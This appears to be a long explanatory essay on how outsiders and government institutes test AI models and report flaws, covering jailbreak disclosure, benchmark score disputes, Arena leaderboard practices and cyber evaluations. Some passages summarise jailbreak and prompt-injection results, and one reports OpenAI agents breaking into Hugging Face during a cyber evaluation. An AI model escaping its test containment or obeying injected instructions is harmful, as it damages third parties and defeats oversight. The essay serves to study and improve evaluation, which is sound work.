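The usual procedure for ordinary software is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor reproduces the fault and issues a patch, and the finder publishes after the patch or a deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, gives vendors 120 days, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in software security research. In 2025, Google's Chrome team took a median of 44 days to fix faults reported by outsiders.

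This works best when a fault is either present or absent. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on one attempt in 20. An engineer who tries it ten times has a

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes as well as the prompt. After a claimed fix, by the rule of three, the tester needs about 60 clean attempts to conclude that the rate has fallen below 5%. Unannounced updates make this harder still, because the engineer and the tester may be trying different versions.

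A vendor can often repair ordinary software by rewriting the faulty code. An AI developer can train a model further or add a filter, but someone may find another wording that gets around the fix. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy as excluding some issues because they "cannot be fixed directly".

One flaw can also affect many companies. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that infers the topic of an encrypted chat from the pattern of its network traffic. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. OpenAI and xAI had added protections by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix the problem, and several never answered despite repeated messages.

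Some security specialists think people exaggerate the differences between AI and other software. Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, argued at a workshop that finding AI vulnerabilities is very similar to finding software ones, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University said that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Whisper Leak supports their view, since companies could fix it in the software around the model. But security teams probably see few biased loan decisions or dangerous answers to teenagers, and existing procedures help much less with those.

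### A standard report and a shared coordination centre

In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed changes to how flaws are reported. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which has long campaigned for legal protection for testers, summarises the problem they saw as many researchers reporting nothing and others telling one developer about a flaw that several more have. The co-authors wanted testers to file reports in a standard format, and developers to run disclosure programmes that legally protect testers and cover far more than security. They also proposed a shared coordination centre that would pass each report to every company affected.

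Such a centre could have spared the Whisper Leak team much of the work of contacting 28 providers. But it would also hold details of unfixed flaws from the whole industry, which would make it a target for attackers.

FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, puts part of the plan into practice. They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two forms asked whether the tester had already made the finding public, although the people who receive reports said they need to know this to decide what to handle first.

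FLARE-AI first asks users three yes-or-no questions about whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the user answers yes to the last question, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because even submitting the evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a full report can have up to 30, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, and a session identifier that helps the developer find the session in its logs. Users can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The tool keeps no copy by default.

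Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers wanted more detail and testers wanted a shorter form, so most fields are optional. Security researchers also tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. They found some terms ambiguous, wanted an "unknown" option and had nowhere to explain the files they uploaded. Other comments led to separate ratings for harm to one person and harm to society, since a chatbot's flattery might do little damage to each user but a lot across millions. The label "policy violations" sounded as if the reporter was admitting to one, so it was changed to "potential policy violations".

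These sessions improved the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave for later research whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Easier reporting may only lengthen the queue if developers lack the staff to deal with it. *SoK* found that most software flaws reported in bulk to outside maintainers stay unfixed. One project had sent 2,118 such reports by November 2026, of which 506 had led to a fix.

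### When to hold back details

Some researchers keep working attacks private so that criminals can't copy them. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how well models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, describes the successful approaches only in general terms, such as presenting a request as academic work. The exact prompts are available only to researchers who request them. Before publishing, the researcher told none of the three companies whose models were tested, on the grounds that these approaches were already well known. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a company may know about an approach and still not know which wordings get past its current model.

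*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of AI email assistants, withheld the public reference numbers of the flaws because vendors hadn't yet fixed them.

When researchers withhold their material, mistakes like testing GPT-4 only on prime numbers are harder to catch, and a promise to share it on request helps only while the researcher keeps replying. Delay can also prevent others from repeating a test. The Whisper Leak team collected all its results before the fixes, so nobody can repeat them on the services that have since changed.

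How much to hold back depends on what a reader could do with the material. There is little reason to hide prompts that show bias in loan decisions. A team with a working method for getting weapons instructions from a commercially available model would do better to follow Canada's advice and share the prompts privately. It can still publish its success rate and some harmless examples, and set a date for releasing the rest.

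### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence that an outside audit can change commercial products comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its service as Face++. Each product labelled the person in a photograph male or female. The versions tested were on sale in April and May 2017. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so she had a tie to one of the companies tested.

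Existing test sets were a poor guide to how well the products worked on people with darker skin. In two that the researchers examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. They built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose partly because many of their legislators were women. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-grade Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers combined the three lighter grades into one group and the three darker grades into another. The table gives the share of each group that the products mislabelled.

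| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the overall figures would have concluded that all three products worked fairly well. Breaking the results down by sex alone, or by skin type alone, would still have hidden how badly the products did on darker-skinned women. The test set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so each product's error rate for them has a 95% margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points. That margin is too wide to rank IBM against Face++, but it is much smaller than the gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

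To check whether worse photographs of the African members explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the 437 South African members, whose portraits were of consistent quality and covered a wide range of skin types. The products still mislabelled between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker women, and at most 1.6% of the lighter men. The researchers acknowledge that skin colour itself may not be the cause, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the companies' training data. Their labels also recorded only whether someone appeared to be a man or a woman. Since posed portraits are easy to classify, the researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

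### The re-test

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same test on the products as of August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates had fallen most for darker women, the group with the highest error rates in the first audit. Their error rates fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by between 5.72 and 8.3 points. Darker women were 21.3% of the test set, so improvements for them account for roughly half or more of the overall gain.

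Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, to check whether face analysis had improved across the industry. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.37% of darker women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.50%, both within the range of error rates for the three named companies in 2017. This makes it less likely that the three companies improved because the whole industry did, and more likely that they improved because of the publicity.

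The comparison is still not an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's products on these portraits in 2017, so they might have been even worse then and improved since. The named companies may already have been working on new versions. They also knew what kind of test they had failed, so part of their improvement might not carry over to other photographs.

Amazon disputed the findings in early 2019. It said that the researchers had used an outdated version of its Rekognition software, and that they had tested facial analysis, which labels traits such as sex, while the public was concerned about facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses human faces needs checking for bias. Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing someone's sex isn't an error rate for identifying suspects, but this doesn't make the study's result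 wrong, because the study measured the first. A newer version might have done better, but outsiders could find out only by testing it.

According to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, many organisations cited Gender Shades when they later suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. But the audit had not measured identification, which Buolamwini and Gebru had left for future work.

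### How often do developers respond?

Gender Shades had advantages that a test of a chatbot usually lacks. Every photograph had an agreed label, the fault could be measured as one number for each group, and researchers could reuse the same portraits a year later. A chatbot can fail in many more ways, and a company can make it pass a published set of prompts without changing how it responds to similar ones. The case shows that naming companies can get them to fix a fault that is easy to measure and embarrassing to leave alone. It is much weaker evidence that naming them would reduce jailbreaks, which companies say they can't fully prevent.

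Recent studies suggest how companies respond, though they count different things. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* reports that 22 of the 67 vendors contacted acknowledged the problem. All four makers of the underlying frameworks replied, compared with 18 of the 63 companies that sold email assistants. None of the acknowledged flaws had been fixed when the paper appeared. Whisper Leak had a better outcome at several large providers, perhaps because they have bigger security teams.

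Public records show even less about how developers respond. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, have tagged 3.4% of submitted reports as official responses since they began using that tag, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). These 163 reports cover 48 incidents, and some record the reactions of people other than the developer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to investors. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents themselves, and only 23 led to a filing that named the technology or harm involved. These figures don't measure how often companies repair their products, because a company can do so without telling investors or reporting the repair to a database.

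*What Comes After Harm?* found that when companies do react in public, they most often issue statements. Changes to laws or policies, compensation and withdrawal of a product each appeared in fewer than 8% of cases.

To find out what reporting achieves, someone would have to log reports as testers send them, then repeat each test after a fixed period on the systems of companies that received a report and of similar companies that didn't. Such follow-up is rare. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that most audits of AI systems still happen only once, even though companies often change the systems without telling anyone.

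## How do outside results compare with developers' own?

Developers can test a model before release, turn off its filters and study its internals. They can also afford larger samples. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic averaged 25 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. At HAL's average price per attempt, those 12,500 attempts would cost an outside team about $23,000.

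A good score helps sell a model, so developers have a stake in the results they report, and their own staff choose the harness, settings and benchmarks. Developers can mislead readers without publishing any false numbers, mainly through what they leave out.

### What each side reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published at their models' release with 248 sources that appeared afterwards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers alone produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested their own models alongside rivals'.

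The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report's coverage of each subject from 0 to 3: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it properly. For environmental impact and financial costs, they looked for figures on hardware and resources instead of benchmark results.

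Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' scored 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They searched for outside papers subject by subject, so every outside paper in the sample had evaluated its subject, whereas a developer's release report scored zero on every subject it omitted. The averages are good evidence that developers leave a lot out, but not that an outsider's test of bias is three times as thorough as a developer's.

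The scores also measure how fully people described a test rather than how good the test was, so the study that tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers might well have earned a 3.

The table gives average scores for the release reports of five well-known developers.

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Privacy | Labour | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
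| Meta | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.0 | 0.11 | 0.0 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.32 |

Developers and outsiders both report most consistently on sensitive content, which can embarrass a company's business customers. Outsiders cover bias and unequal performance much more fully than developers do. Both rarely cover labour. Only about 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned it, and there were almost no outside studies of it.

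Outsiders can't easily fill that gap, because they would need to know how many people a company hired, where, and what it paid them. They also can't estimate a model's emissions well without knowing how much computing went into it and where the data centre is, and some computing suppliers won't even give a postcode.

Developers' scores for reporting on the environment fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023 and averaged 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues also report a decline for bias, but this is less certain because the average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter they covered. One of ten developer staff interviewed said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies stay silent about the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but the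 fall in environmental reporting fits what they said, since companies that once published such figures evidently knew how to produce them.

Outside evaluators mostly test popular American models, followed by Chinese ones, so their coverage has gaps too. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by METR, Apollo Research and AISI, which cover subjects such as biosecurity, so the study's averages don't describe who tests for dangerous capabilities.

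### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a benchmark the company funded, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI got about 10% from the released model the following April, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI’s o3* (2025).

Chance is not a plausible explanation. OpenAI's result probably came from an early set of 180 problems and Epoch's came from 290, so the standard error of the difference is

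√(0.25 × 0.75/180 + 0.10 × 0.90/290) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. The gap is about four times that.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the documentation for the original benchmark, OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, given the model more compute per problem, or tested it on different problems. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's tests, so it could only list possibilities.

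The change of problems probably can't account for the gap by itself. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 solved. If Epoch's larger set of 290 kept the old problems, and o3 solved the same 45 but none of the new ones, it would score 16%. Epoch had moved ten problems to a public set. Even if o3 had solved all ten, the remaining 35 would give 12%, still slightly higher than Epoch's result.

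Computing power is a more likely explanation for the gap. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement of o3 gave two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's April result agrees with the lower one. Glazer didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher one, but suggested it may have used extreme computing power, tools, a better harness or a majority vote among several answers. He was fairly sure that no customer could get that score from the model.

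ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December 2024 preview and had less computing power available for each answer. ARC Prize tested both on its ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The preview scored 76%, and 88% without the limits on computing, while the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

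The same outside organisation ran both tests, so a difference between OpenAI's methods and an outsider's can't explain this drop. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power either, because OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but hadn't trained the released model on it directly.

Outside results can differ from a developer's even without a long delay between a model's preview and release. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that the smaller o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt. Epoch got 11% with its own harness, which also let models run Python. OpenAI specified first attempts, so a majority vote can't explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are the harness, the amount of computing used and the choice of problems.

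The most likely explanation for the gap in o3's scores is that OpenAI gave its preview far more computing than customers could buy, and perhaps a better harness. Nobody outside the company has run the December model with the December settings, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The 25% may accurately reflect what OpenAI achieved, but the 10% was more useful to a mathematician deciding whether to pay for o3 in April.

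Open weights make this kind of dispute easier to investigate. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the AI writing company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that he presented as the strongest open-weight model. Outsiders who downloaded it couldn't reproduce his published scores. Shumer first blamed a faulty upload, but replacement files did not end the dispute. The doubts surfaced within days because anyone with enough computing power could run the weights. If he had offered the model only through a website, testers would have had to trust him about which model was answering.

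### The best of 27

A developer can also influence which outside results the public sees. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which on Arena's scale gives model A a chance of

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

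of beating model B, where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 20 points gives 53%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish a score only for the one they released. They collected a sample of Arena votes between January and March 2025 and traced 27 private variants to Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google, but found none from academic laboratories.

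Private tests can inflate a score even if every variant is equally good. Suppose that 27 variants have the same true rating, and that chance shifts each measured rating by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company keeps the highest. Its expected error is

10 × ∫ 27 *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)²⁶ d*z* ≈ 10 × 2.0 = 20 points,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a single standardised error falls below *z*. The integral averages the largest of 27 such errors. A quicker check gives a similar answer. One variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%.

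An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a 95% margin of roughly 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

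Arena replied that the two identical copies' intervals overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its best score takes advantage of that noise.

Arena's stronger reply is that the inflation fades. Votes keep arriving after release, and the new ones don't favour the lucky variant. If the private votes and the new votes all count equally, the expected inflation falls to

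20 × (private votes) / (private votes + new votes).

If a model had 3,000 private votes, 10 points of inflation would remain after 3,000 new votes and 2 points after 27,000. The inflation is therefore largest around the launch, when journalists and customers are paying most attention. It would disappear immediately if Arena discarded the private votes. Arena's own analysis estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

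Singh and colleagues' estimate of the size of the effect is weaker than their argument that it exists. They report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from twenty in their main text, even though more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. The expected gain from 20 variants is 1.87 times that spread, so the researchers could have obtained almost any figure by changing the spread.

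Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them can be genuine improvement. Arena considers it a good thing that private tests help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues answer that the chosen variant may only be the best at pleasing Arena's voters. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an automated judge, so this result doesn't measure the gain on the live leaderboard.

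The two sides also disagree about who gets the votes. Arena objected to the figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with only their weights open another 29.7%, which together come close to Arena's number. Arena also denies favouring large companies and says that any developer may submit private variants if it has capacity. Arena helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues disclose an interest in the leaderboard's rules, since Cohere's models compete on it.

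Collecting fresh votes doesn't help when the model on the leaderboard differs from the one customers receive. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, Arena said that Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

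Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires the developer of a model listed shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. It also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release, and keeps a public list of retired models.

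Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many could be tested, for example to three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test multiple variants, subject to capacity, learn the results privately and choose among them. Willison had criticised Arena's first response for not addressing this point. He argued that the unpublished scores would help people judge how well each company builds models. Leaderboard readers can't tell whether a company needed two attempts or 27 to reach its rating.

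### Why scores change between system cards

Developers also report scores in their system cards. A reader who wants to follow progress might line up the SWE-bench Verified scores from several cards, but the companies have measured them in different ways:

- Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off.
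- For Opus 4.5, Anthropic averaged five attempts. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25. For Opus 4.7, it went back to five, at maximum reasoning effort.
- OpenAI used 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards, usually averaging four attempts, until it stopped reporting the benchmark.
- Google averaged ten attempts for Gemini 3.

Some of these differences matter more than others. Averaging more attempts only makes a score steadier, but leaving out tasks can shift it. A model that scores 80% on OpenAI's 477 tasks would score between 76.3% and 80.9% on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23. That 4.6-point range is larger than the gains in many launch announcements. Turning on reasoning can have an even larger effect. If a developer turns it on between one card and the next, a rise in the score reflects both the new model's ability and the new setting.

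Majority voting raises scores. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, OpenAI published results for o1 based on the most common of 64 answers, and for o3 based on the most common of eight. Suppose a model gets a question right on 60% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer on the rest. With ties settled by a coin toss, the most common answer is right about 71% of the time with eight answers and about 95% with 64, though the model is no better at mathematics. By GPT-5, OpenAI had dropped the vote and added tools, which changed the test again.

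Companies have understandable reasons for some of these changes. A new model may need different tools to perform well, or a technical fault just before launch may spoil several runs. But the changes make it risky to treat a series of system cards as a record of progress, or to compare companies by copying their scores into one table.

An outside tester can run every company's model in the same harness, which no single system card guarantees. But outside scores can become outdated when the tester changes its setup or the benchmark. In November 2025 Epoch AI increased the amount of text each model could use on a FrontierMath problem tenfold because newer models were running out, and it reran only some recent models. In June 2026 it corrected or removed faulty problems throughout the benchmark, 42% of the total according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores from before that date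 aren't comparable with later ones. Epoch numbers each version and keeps a public log of the changes, so readers can see when scores stopped being comparable.

Faults in the public API can also lower the scores that outsiders measure. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro soon after its release, requests for 10 of the 290 problems kept failing, and Epoch marked those problems wrong. The model scored 38%, but could have scored up to 41% if every request had gone through. Google's own staff could more easily have fixed the connection and rerun the problems.

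STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about their tests. It begins with tests of chemical and biological dangers, where a low score can help justify a release. Developers should explain which threat a test represents, how they built and scored it, which version of the model they tested and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities. They should also report the uncertainty in the results, compare the model's performance with a human or other baseline, and explain how they reached their conclusion.

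Developers could follow STREAM and still choose different harnesses, so their scores might not be comparable. But readers would know about the differences before drawing conclusions from the scores. Outsiders with the right access could also rerun the test under the same conditions, which Epoch couldn't do with o3.

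## What can government institutes test that small teams cannot?

Government institutes often have the access that Epoch lacked when it tried to check OpenAI's score for o3. Developers let them test models before release, sometimes with safety filters off, and some of their staff can work with classified information. But most institutes still need the developer's consent, and politicians can stop them from publishing what they find.

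### Money, powers and access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, but does not state over what period.

The American institute, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller than AISI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts that at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost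 six times its funding. That funding ratio is lower than the Associated Press figure, probably because Transformer also counts half of a $10 million government loan toward CAISI's funding.

A bill in Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work needs closer to $100 million. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

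Neither institute has regulatory powers, so a developer can refuse to hand over a model. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has such powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. For an evaluation, it can require access through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, which could give a few outsiders access that customers cannot buy.

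Voluntary agreements have still given the other two institutes substantial access. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes it easier to tell whether a model lacks an ability or its safeguards blocked the answer. Charnock and colleagues include access to such versions in the lowest of their three access levels.

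The agreements also allow CAISI to test in classified settings. Evaluators might need classified data on existing pathogens, for example, to test whether a model helps a novice to engineer a dangerous one. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues say that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. But they warn against exaggerating the need for clearances. Much of the testing for biological risk measures how well a model explains methods or troubleshoots an experiment, and an outside biologist can write questions for those tests.

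Thurnherr and colleagues would give governments a larger role where a test needs secrecy or where both developers and outside groups stand to gain from a favourable result. They see more use for outside groups where testers must try unproven methods or where several teams should repeat the same work.

### Three successes in ten

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's computer network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

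Few small teams could have run this test, but the result is as uncertain as any other based on ten attempts. The exact 95% interval for a success rate uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit *p*₁ and upper limit *p*₂ satisfy

P(3 or more successes in 10, if the true rate is *p*₁) = 0.025

P(3 or fewer successes in 10, if the true rate is *p*₂) = 0.025,

which gives a range of about 7% to 65%.

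For some decisions, the width of that range hardly matters. Three successes show that the model can complete the attack, and an attacker can keep trying. Even at a true success rate of 7%, ten attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. The width matters much more when comparing two models or judging whether a model has improved.

AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview before May, and it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for both the earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, chance would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The case for a real improvement is stronger than this comparison suggests, because the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts, according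 to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

More attempts would help, but they are expensive even for a government. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts could use a billion, or 40% of what HAL used for all 21,730 of its rollouts. Measuring a 30% success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 attempts, which could use up to 8.1 billion tokens. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that would cost $8,100 for one model on one simulation.

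A team can't avoid the expense by setting a lower token limit, because the models were still improving at 100 million tokens. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

AISI also has a larger collection of shorter cyber tasks, which it uses to estimate how long a task models can complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Even with privileged access, AISI couldn't tell by how much, because the collection had too few tasks that were hard for these models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A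 model that could solve only 60% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of being able to solve all six.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones, because they had no active defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it is inside the network, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended one. It plans to add monitoring and active defences to later tests.

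Tests that let a model attack computer systems can also do real damage if the containment fails. OpenAI's agents were in a cyber evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee that oversees the government's work on science and technology, cited the incident in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient.

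### What outsiders could check about DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so an outside team could repeat much of this work without CAISI's connections. The findings below come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

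| Finding | What a repeat would need |
|---|---|
| The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | The public benchmarks are enough for a partial check; the private ones are out of reach |
| One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance | The prices charged at the time |
| Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than US frontier models | The same simulated environment and attacks |
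| With a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models | The technique and a comparable set of requests |
| DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | The list of narratives and the marking rule |
| Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | Past download counts from the sites that host them |

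A small team could check the jailbreaking result with about a hundred requests. If it sent 50 to each model, and DeepSeek's model answered 47 while a US model answered 4, the Wilson intervals would be 84% to 98% for DeepSeek's model and 3% to 19% for the US model, which is a clear difference. The team would still need to consider what it could safely publish and whether the US companies might close its accounts.

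Years later, the team could also repeat the tests of DeepSeek's models and of gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has released. GPT-5 and Opus 4 may no longer be available by then.

Some of the headline figures are hard to interpret. "12 times more likely" could describe rates of 12% and 1%, or of 60% and 5%, which would mean very different things to a company choosing an agent. "Over 20% more tasks" could be a relative difference (60% against 50%) or a difference in percentage points (70% against 50%). The comparison of safeguards may also partly reflect filters outside the models. A customer who uses GPT-5 through OpenAI's API gets whatever filters the company runs around it, but someone who runs DeepSeek's weights at home gets only the model. A separate score for gpt-oss would be the fairest comparison, because its users can also run it without a company's filters.

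The strongest objections are to the government's conclusions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". All three foreign models were made by DeepSeek, so the evaluation can't show whether foreign models in general perform worse. A French model might have done much better. CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government. This is reasonable to measure, but without a similar test of claims favoured by other governments, it doesn't show which models are more prone to propaganda in general.

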